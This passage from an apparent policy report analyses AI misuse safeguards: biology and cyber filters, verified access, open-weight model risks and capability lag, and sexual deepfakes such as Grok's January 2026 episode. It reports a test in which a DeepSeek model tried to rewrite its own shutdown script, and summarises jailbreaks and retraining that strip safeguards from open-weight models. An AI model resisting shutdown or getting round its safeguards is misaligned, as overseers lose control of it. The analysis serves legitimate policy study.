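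A company also has a commercial interest in finding that its competitor is careless, and it decides for itself which safeguards are "comparable". The promise to stay more protective than the competitor is a weak limit if the competitor has almost no protection. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, says the framework as a whole "isn't much of a commitment". If the ordinary requirements are vague, outsiders would find it harder to notice an unannounced adjustment.

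OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause for Astra. It announced no such adjustment in its safety overview, and it strengthened its protections against cyber misuse for that launch. Anthropic came closer to acting on this reasoning when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, but the policy still includes filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Four months later, Fable 5 had a much broader biology filter than the narrow one Anthropic had used before.

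### The cost to legitimate users

Anthropic found that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered a fallback to the weaker model, but the burden falls heavily on a few professions. A virologist could trigger the filter nearly every day, while an accountant may never trigger it. Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its generally available models block most cybersecurity work.

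Anthropic's biology filter for Claude Fable 5 initially blocked almost all biology requests. Anthropic accepted this because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards and some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the classifier and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks, where a request goes to a weaker model, by about 85%. Afterward, questions about symptoms and lab results got through far more often. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists and drug developers couldn't use Fable 5 for their main work.

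Anthropic has also loosened its cybersecurity filter slightly. The company says in the Fable 5.1 system card that the model lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code, though it still aims to block the same risky exchanges as before.

False alarms are hard to avoid when misuse is rare. Suppose one in 1,000 security requests is malicious, and a classifier blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 5% of the harmless ones. Of every 1,000 requests, it blocks about 51, of which about 50 are harmless. A more accurate classifier would help, but some harmful and harmless requests are identical. For example, someone developing a live vaccine has to grow the same pathogen as someone making a weapon.

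Security professionals whose requests are blocked can turn to the same unfiltered models as blocked misusers. It is unclear how many do, but even a small shift in the overall market could matter. Suppose that security professionals make up a tenth of the market, and that adopting providers serve 80% of them and 80% of customers overall. If half of the professionals using adopting providers switch to unfiltered models, those providers' share of all customers falls only from 80% to 76%, but their share of security professionals falls from 80% to 40%. Unfiltered models would then become better known among security professionals, which would make the gaps in coverage easier for misusers to find.

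Defenders also lose when a strong model is shut down completely. The same tools can help attackers and defenders, a dilemma Stokel-Walker (2026) described after the June shutdown in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*. If defenders find substitutes more slowly than sophisticated adversaries, as Commey assumes, a long shutdown could hurt defenders more.

### What verified access changes

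Verified access lets a provider treat the same request differently depending on who sends it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels, which the company introduced in October.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
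| Red Team Access | Authorized test attacks, exploit development | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized test attacks on critical infrastructure | Organizations | 25 | None |

An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm without recognized accreditation needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with security certificates and evidence of recent work. Anthropic and the American government together review every application for Specialized Access. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data at every level, and it generally requires approved users to let it keep their data.

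These checks make it harder to succeed with a false story like the ones that worked on Gemini and Anthropic's coding tool. They also improve monitoring, because investigators start with a verified name. But approved accounts are worth stealing, so Anthropic requires extra login security at all levels and background checks on staff at the two higher levels.

The programme leaves out some legitimate users. Independent researchers can get only Defense Access, so those who develop exploits for a living have to join an organization or find another model. Approved users may still have some requests refused. Reviews for Red Team Access were taking over two weeks because of high demand, which shows that many professionals would rather apply than rely entirely on unfiltered models.

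Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar route for biologists, in which organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos through a Life Sciences Verification Program, while the public Fable model keeps its filters.

Verification can also pay for itself, which DNA screening usually doesn't. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. A company that checks its customers can sell them abilities it would otherwise have to withhold, so it has a business reason to check them. The same motive could lead it to approve paying customers too easily, especially if rivals compete with lighter checks.

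## AI models released for download

Anthropic was able to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026 and bring it back with a new classifier because the model was available only through servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. The developer of an open-weight model gives up this control on release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025 that has been downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

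### Why a download differs from one more unprotected provider

A DNA company that starts screening next year raises coverage from then on. The developer of an open-weight model can put better safeguards on its next release, but copies of the last one stay in use. For any given ability, coverage by capability can therefore fall but hardly ever rises again. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe the same asymmetry in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*: a company can release a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once they are out. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), a Chinese company whose GLM models are among the most capable that anyone can download.

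A website that hosts a model can remove it. Bengio and colleagues consider removal a significant barrier to many casual misusers, though a motivated person can still find a copy elsewhere.

The developer can't monitor private copies, but some use remains visible because many customers run open-weight models on a company's servers. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, offers its models both for download and on its own servers, but the download doesn't include the servers' filters. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% with them. The test measured whether the model accepts being switched off, not whether it helps criminals, but it gives a rough idea of how much such filters can change a model's behavior.

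A downloaded model includes the refusals its developer trained into it, but Casper and colleagues think that enough retraining can undo them in any model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, says that removing them from Z.AI's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. That price would deter a teenager but not a fraud gang. Only one person has to pay it, because altered copies are as easy to share as the original. Casper and colleagues say that thousands of text models with disabled safeguards already exist.

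### How filters on hosted models buy time

Suppose open-weight models match a dangerous ability some months after hosted models reach it. During this delay, called the capability lag, filters on hosted models can withhold the ability from everyone. Afterward, a refused user who can run an open-weight model has a substitute, and the filters protect only against people who don't look for one.

The size of the benefit depends on $L$ and on the period that matters. Suppose that new misusers appear at a steady rate, that every hosted provider has filters, and that these stop 82% of misusers, the figure for full coverage when half give up after a refusal. If everyone switches to an open-weight model as soon as one is good enough, the share of misusers stopped over the first two years is

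$$0.82 \times \frac{L}{24}$$

This is 14% if $L$ is four months and 27% if it is eight. The true share should be higher, since some people will keep using the hosted models they know. But it could be lower, because some of those stopped in the first months will try again when an open-weight model arrives.

A delay of this kind is much more useful if people build defences during it. Suppose defenders get early access to a model that finds software flaws, and each month they repair 15% of the flaws that remain. If attackers get an equally good model $L$ months later, the share of flaws still open is $0.85^L$, or 52% after four months and 27% after eight. If the defenders repair nothing, all the flaws remain and the filters have only postponed the attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the lag "a preparation time"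 for this reason.

The idea has had one clear test. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave it only to selected defenders. About five months later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 had similar abilities, so $L$ was roughly five months. The paper says the defenders had by then found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

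However, users remain exposed to a flaw until they receive the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by a research group that tracks AI progress, includes a study of security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users as updates. GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Until the update arrives, a public fix can help attackers more than users, so the number of flaws found overstates how much safer the five months made people.

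Biological defences usually take longer to build than software patches. The American DNA screening policy of November 2026 will take 11 months to come fully into force, longer than any lag researchers measured this year.

### How long the lag is

Epoch AI, UK AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have published estimates. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI, which is part of the American standards agency NIST, to evaluate leading Chinese models. CAISI's studies include an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

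| Ability | Source | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | Index that merges many benchmarks |
| Overall | CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months | 16 benchmarks, some of them private |
| Overall | CAISI on GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months | Similar scores to GPT-5.2 |
| Cyber | CAISI on GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 4 months | Similar scores to Claude Opus 4.6 |
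| Cyber | UK AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | 70 short tasks and simulated networks |
| Cyber | Epoch AI on GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Index of cyber ability |

Epoch AI's overall figure of four months comes from taking the best open-weight model available on each day between 1 January and 28 May and finding the most recent date on which the leading hosted model was not clearly better. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the data and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, which is a generous standard. Requiring it to have the higher score outright raises the lag to six months. In October 2025, Epoch had found an average lag of three months for the period since 2023, so the overall lag has, if anything, grown slightly.

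CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro is longer mainly because of the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own results, the model was about as capable as hosted models released two months earlier. CAISI included private tests, which developers can't easily practise on, and found the model closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On one private programming test, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Epoch acknowledges that its own estimate may be too short because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. The estimate may also be too short because the leading companies don't always release their best models.

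UK AISI tested cyber ability in two ways. On a set of 70 tasks ranging from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best hosted models from four months earlier. In a simulated company network, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months before it. UK AISI places less weight on the second result because it had fewer networks than tasks. Its internal tests in 2025 had put the cyber lag at 6 to 10 months, so it sees the gap narrowing, though Epoch's later estimate of 6 to 7 months casts some doubt on that trend. A summary republished by 4o4 AI gives a lag of 5.7 months for the older GLM-5, based on how long the tasks a model completes would take a professional.

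Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate of the lag for biology. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the think tank CNAS, says that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, scored 38.6% on a test of virology skills, against a human average of 22.6%. That score doesn't show that the model could help a novice make a virus, and the trial with 153 novices found that models from mid-2025 gave little such help. In August 2026, Anthropic still thought Fable 5 offered biological help that nobody could get elsewhere. If so, open-weight models still lagged at that time, but it is not known by how long.

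Hosted providers partly control the lag $L$. The House committees say that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using false accounts to collect answers from American models and reproduce their abilities. Filters against such copying could lengthen the lag, which would make the filters against misuse more valuable.

### What evaluators found in open-weight models

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so the results show what a user gets without any filters from Z.AI. CAISI's main test of offensive ability, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in a component of the Chrome browser and scores how powerful an attack it can build from each. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used both ExploitBench and the 32-step network to test Kimi K3, a larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

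| Model | Access | ExploitBench score | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Hosted, selected users | 57% | Not given separately |
| GPT-5.5 | Hosted | 41% | Not given separately |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Hosted | 38% | Not given separately |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 32% | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 21% to 24% | 11 |

The most cyber-capable American models averaged 28.5 steps on the network. The evaluators switched off the hosted models' outer filters to measure their full ability. An ordinary customer of GPT-5.5 would therefore get less help than the table indicates, while someone who downloads Kimi K3 gets that model's full ability.

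The gap was widest for the most serious kind of attack, in which an intruder can run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the best models achieved it for about 20. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated network in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone gives it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders or alarms, so a real one would usually be harder to attack.

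GLM-5.2's compliance with harmful requests depended on how CAISI phrased them. The model refused most of the 30 cyber requests that had an openly malicious purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. It refused none of the 10 ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating any bad intention. On sensitive biology questions, it answered less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only what users can get by asking, and anyone with a copy can remove the refusals.

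Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks either. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Z.AI, which makes GLM-5.3, and has an interest in this comparison. However, CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. GLM-5.3 may not equal Mythos Preview, since the lag of 6 to 7 months that Epoch found suggests it is slightly weaker across a wider range of cyber tests.

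Criminals have begun to use such models. The House committees cite public reports that someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October 2026. The attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

### What developers can do before release

A developer can't add protection to a model after releasing it for download, so it has to do so beforehand. One option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and nobody can restore it just by removing the model's refusals. Bengio and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which this filtering was ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences added after training. Casper and colleagues report that one such filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train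 the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

Several studies found that filtering training data greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks. But a study of gpt-oss found that the filter used for that model was ineffective, and Casper and colleagues suspect that details of the method matter a lot. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or general habits such as rudeness. It is unclear whether it can work for hacking, because a model that has never learned how attacks work would also be poor at defending against them. This is a serious limit, because the evidence of danger from open-weight models is strongest for cyber ability.

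Developers can also try to make a model forget what it has learned, or train it to resist tampering. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes these techniques as easy to reverse with a small amount of further training.

Worst-case testing estimates what a model could do in the hands of someone determined to misuse it. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained copies of it for harmful purposes and reported that they did not reach the company's High threshold. This is the right kind of test because it doesn't rely on safeguards that a user can remove. But the data filter was weak, so gpt-oss probably passed because it wasn't capable enough to reach the threshold, and a stronger model with the same protections might fail. The test also covers only the methods available at the time, and people will still be using downloaded copies of the model when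 better methods are developed.

In a staged release, the developer gives a model to progressively larger groups and can change its plans if something goes wrong. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence. The 11 days between the hosted launch and the planned deadline for the weights were enough for outsiders to discover that the safeguards didn't prevent offensive work, but a staged release protects people only if the developer is willing to hold the model back.

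DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December 2026 that would make it possible to withhold a model's weights. The policy requires separate approval for hosting a model and for publishing its weights. DeepSeek compares each model with the best open-weight and hosted models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation and loss of control. If a model is weaker than the best open-weight one in a given area, DeepSeek can release it under standard procedures. If it matches or beats that model but not the leading hosted ones, DeepSeek must reduce the risks, test the new model without external filters, consider a phased release and get its ethics committee's approval. If it reaches the level of the leading hosted models, DeepSeek can publish the weights only after showing that the model stays below certain "red lines" by a safety margin.

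According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek's policy relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and the company doesn't promise to publish its full analysis for the most capable models. The testing that ChinaTechNews describes removes the outer filters but doesn't retrain the model to cause harm, so it is less demanding than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. The policy is too new to have been used in any release decision.

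### The marginal-risk argument and its critics

DeepSeek's lowest tier and Google's reasoning about its own releases are both based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. That risk is small if misusers can already download a better model. Withholding a model therefore gives only three months of protection if a rival would release an equally good one three months later.

This argument is sound for a single release, but Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases can add up. If each new model raises the risk by 5%, and each developer considers that acceptable, the risk doubles after 15 releases without anyone having approved a doubling. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the year 2021 in OpenAI's biology threshold, avoids this problem, but DeepSeek compares each model with whatever is available at the time.

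Models can also differ in cost, which a comparison of ability leaves out. UK AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the weaker of the two open-weight models, so it would have counted as low-risk in a comparison of ability with GLM-5.2. But GLM-5.2 cost nearly 40 times as much to run, and for an attacker who wants to try many targets, that difference could matter more than the difference in skill.

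Openness also has benefits that counting misusers does not measure. Bengio and colleagues mention that people with little money can adapt an open-weight model to a language or profession that large companies ignore, and that hospitals or firms can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Some safety research requires direct access to a model's parameters, and UK AISI says it depends on such access. Users of open-weight models are also safe from a sudden withdrawal like that of Fable 5. Tse and colleagues add that openness keeps a few companies and countries from controlling the technology.

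People disagree most about how much open models help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls this overstated because hospitals can't adapt as fast as ransomware gangs, which can change their methods in a week. He thinks the industry shouldn't release dangerous capabilities openly at all.

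Delaying open-weight releases partly reconciles the arguments for openness and restriction. Defenders can get a head start through verified access to hosted models, and the open-weight version can follow once the most important systems have been repaired. This helps large organizations more than it helps those who benefit most from openness, such as a small hospital or a lone researcher who doesn't qualify for access. It would also require open-weight developers to wait, which few governments ask them to do. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary review of advanced models for cyber risk doesn't seem to cover open ones.

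### Hardware and skill

Not everyone who can download a model can run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026). At one byte per parameter, they take up 2,800 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least 35 chips, which would cost more than $1 million at $30,000 each. Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from misusers with plenty of resources.

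Misusers can rent chips instead of buying them. At $2 per chip-hour, 35 H100s cost $70 an hour, and many providers that rent chips for such small jobs don't check their customers. Some companies also run open-weight models for paying users, who then don't need to buy or rent chips. These companies could apply their own filters, but a misuser can choose one that doesn't.

Hardware requirements add a further delay for people who want to run models on their own computers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. An ability that reaches large open-weight models after four to eight months might therefore reach an ordinary gaming computer within about a year. The delay gives some extra protection against casual misusers, who would rather not leave a payment record with a cloud company.

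Skill is a similar obstacle. The evaluators gave Kimi K3 its first foothold in the network, which a real attacker would have to find. Removing safeguards also takes some expertise, but people who lack it can download a copy that someone else has altered. In biology, the laboratory work remains a larger obstacle. Screening DNA orders becomes more important once an open-weight model can give good advice, because the order may be the first step anyone can observe.

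### How readily ordinary customers switch

Business customers can easily change models when they have no need to hide what they are doing. The two House committees began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models in April 2026 and published their report on 20 November. After obtaining documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, they concluded that startups and large companies were increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models because these were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

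CNAS found Chinese models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of models, at as little as a seventeenth of the price of comparable American ones. Customers there can move to a new model quickly. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and that it was among the ten most-used models on the service by the end of the month.

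This evidence bears on how hard it is to switch models, but it doesn't show what misusers do after a refusal. The companies switched to save money, and most had probably never had a filter block anything they needed. The committees are also arguing against Chinese technology, and they admit that much of its use is hard to track. Still, if a large company will rebuild part of its product around another model to save money, a criminal whose request is refused has little reason to stay with the first provider.

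The shift also reduces the share of use that passes through a hosted provider's filters and makes a casual misuser more likely to already have an unfiltered model. The committees want the United States to build its own competitive open-weight models. That would reduce dependence on China, but an American model that anyone can download would be just as hard to monitor or recall.

Chinese models may become less openly available even without American action. The committees note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. These changes, together with DeepSeek's new policy, could lengthen the capability lag for future abilities. They would not affect GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, which people can keep using for as long as they have a copy.

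## Image generators and sexual deepfakes

People use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people so often that researchers can count the results, which is impossible for bioweapons and hard for cyberattacks. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and abuse online, found 181 "nudify" websites in *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026). These sites turn an uploaded photo of a real person into a sexual image or video, and their users mostly target women and girls. The sites had about 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, though someone who visited two sites may be counted twice.

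### Who blocks these images

The large hosted image services generally refuse to undress a real person, using trained refusals and classifiers like those on text models. These filters inconvenience honest customers less than filters on biology or cybersecurity do, because hardly anyone has a good reason to make a nude picture of someone without their consent. In February 2026, a group of internet safety organizations called for a complete ban on nudify services, according to Mantzarlis (2026) in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*.

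Nudify services are built to make sexual deepfakes. Most give away one to five images and then sell credits or subscriptions. According to Koever (2026), *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, a new user needs only an email address and an ordinary portrait of the victim.

Open-weight image models are the other main source. Users can adapt one to a particular person with a small add-on file called an adapter, and *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that making an adapter now takes little time, computing power or expertise. People without that skill can ask a stranger. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) draws on 3,661 threads, collected over 41 days, from a community on the anonymous forum 4chan where some users request fake nudes and others make them. ISD found that some makers seemed to do it for admiration. Lack of skill is therefore a weak obstacle here, although it still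 protects people against homemade viruses.

Services without safeguards are also easy to find. A quarter of the visits to the ten largest nudify sites came from unpaid search results, and just over half came from people who went straight to the site. So in the model, $v$, the chance that a misuser can pick out a supplier without the safeguard, must be close to 1 for anyone who looks. Safeguards on the large services mainly stop people who don't look, and it became clear in January 2026 that there can be many such people.

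### Grok in January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which in late 2025 also owned the social network X. At that time, a user could reply to a woman's photo on X, tag Grok's account and ask for a version with fewer clothes. Grok then posted the result publicly, where the woman could see it too.

Interest in Grok's images rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

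Conger and colleagues at *The New York Times* ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January. One model detected women and the other classified whether the image was sexual, and the reporters checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualized, which CCDH scaled up to an estimate of about 3 million out of 4.6 million. CCDH's figure is higher partly because it includes men and children. In a third count, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people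 in "minimal attire" in 53% of about 20,000 images, mostly from the last week of December.

The three counts are fairly consistent, but none shows how many of the people pictured had consented. CCDH also counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, so many of its 3 million images are much milder than what a nudify site produces. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children is extrapolated from 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone puts the range at about 19,000 to 28,000, and software can also misjudge a person's age.

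X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January, and the number of images fell significantly. Paying users could still undress people in images, and Grok's website offered this for free (Futurism, 2026). About a week later, X announced that nobody could use Grok's account to put real people in bikinis or other revealing clothes. Grok then ignored most such requests, though it still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

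ISD later counted public requests to Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. It found more than 428,000 between November 2025 and 1 April 2026, mostly from the two weeks around New Year. This total is presumably so far below the number of images because ISD searched for particular wordings. Users still made 33,000 requests in February and 15,000 in March, although Grok seemed to have stopped complying.

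The drop suggests that many users gave up after a small obstacle, as casual misusers do in the model. But the fad would probably have passed anyway, and nobody outside the company can see how many users moved to the app or the website. Some may have left for nudify services with Grok's help. In *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a study for the research company Graphika, Patane found that X users had asked Grok which tools were best for undressing people, and Grok had answered with names and links. A provider that adopts safeguards but gives out such links makes it easier for users to find tools without them.

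Countries including Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first to block Grok, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). Ofcom (2026) published an update on its Grok investigation in October, nine months after opening it.

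The nudify sites already had millions of visitors when people began using Grok in large numbers to make sexual deepfakes, so anyone determined to make such pictures could have done so before. Most of the people who turned to Grok probably did so because the tool was in an app they already had open, not because another company's filter had blocked them. In the simple model, the number of would-be misusers is fixed, but Grok's case suggests that it grows when misuse becomes easy. A large provider without a safeguard can therefore do more damage than its market share implies.

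The episode is an extreme case for two reasons. Musk, one of the best-known people on X, advertised the feature himself. ISD also found that many users wanted to humiliate the woman in public, and X gave them an audience that a nudify site doesn't have. An image generator that lost its filters without publicity and had no social network attached might attract far fewer people.

### After a site closes

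MrDeepfakes was one of the largest sites for sharing sexual deepfakes, especially of celebrities. It shut down in early May 2025 because it had lost "a critical service provider" and data, according to a homepage notice quoted in NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). A week earlier, the House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them on request.

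Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, measured activity in the deepfake sections of three other sites between November 2024 and September 2025. To estimate how busy each section would have been without the new law and the closure, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of ordinary pornographic sections on the same site, chosen to match the deepfake section's activity before the House vote. The estimated effect is the gap between the deepfake section's activity and the control's after the vote. They keep two of the sites anonymous to avoid sending them visitors.

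| Site and section | What they counted | Average weekly gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 (no clear effect) |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 (no clear effect) |

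The calculation was repeated for each ordinary section, as if it had been the target, to check that the gaps weren't due to chance. In the first five rows of the table, the real gap stood out more than any of the false ones. The 4chan board isn't only for deepfakes, but 86% of a sample of 1,000 threads began with a request for one.

This is the best before-and-after evidence on deepfakes. It shows fairly convincingly that activity elsewhere didn't fall, but it is weaker evidence that MrDeepfakes users moved to these sites. MrDeepfakes had about 49,000 posts in seven years, or roughly 130 a week on average, while the gap on Website A alone was 737 a week. Even if MrDeepfakes was much busier by the end, its users can hardly account for the whole gap. Website A also began to pull ahead in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated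 the law or reacted to new British rules. But the comparison sections contain ordinary pornography, so a general rise in interest in AI images during 2025 would produce the same gap.

They also found no sign that the three sites were removing anything, so the law had not yet affected them in practice. The result resembles what happened when British courts blocked only The Pirate Bay and film pirates went elsewhere. It doesn't show what would happen if many deepfake sites closed at once.

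MrDeepfakes was itself a product of displacement. It opened in 2018, just over a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum.

### Model libraries, app stores and lawsuits

Civitai is a website where people share image models and adapters. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found 33,804 adapters there that imitated real people, 15% of the files it surveyed. Civitai banned these adapters in May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment processors. Users moved about 5,000 to Hugging Face, a larger library. That is about 15% of the 33,804, but this share may understate how available the adapters remained, because it counts files rather than use, and anyone who had already downloaded an adapter still has it. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) notes that some banned models stayed available after the removals.

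App stores have also removed nudify apps, with mixed results. ISD easily found such apps in Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026, but the same searches returned none in June. In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*, 2026). In October, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) reported 135 apps that could undress people or put them in sexual videos, found using test accounts for a 13-year-old boy.

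The June and October results are compatible, because the October test used a wider range of searches and also turned up general photo and video tools. Because those tools are among the 135 apps, the apps' 5.5 billion downloads are a poor measure of how many people used them to undress someone. Apps that the stores removed during the test kept working on phones that already had them, so removal mostly affects new users.

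San Francisco also sued the operators of 16 of the websites in August 2024 and later added others. By February 2026, two defendants had settled and 11 sites had shut down, "at least in California", the city attorney, David Chiu, told Mantzarlis. The city was still trying to serve papers on one defendant.

Total traffic to nudify sites hardly changed as some of them closed. Ten leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025). Visits to the main address of one leading service had more than doubled. These figures are consistent with users moving from the closed sites to others, but total traffic would also have stayed steady if the closed sites had few users.

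Comparisons over longer periods don't help, because researchers counted different sites. Graphika found 24 million monthly visitors to 34 providers in 2023, and ISD found 40 million to 181 websites in 2026. The market may have grown, or ISD may have searched more thoroughly. Nobody seems to have published weekly traffic for the remaining services before and after a shutdown or X's restriction of Grok. Analytics companies sell such data, so this study would be fairly cheap.

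### Pressure on shared suppliers

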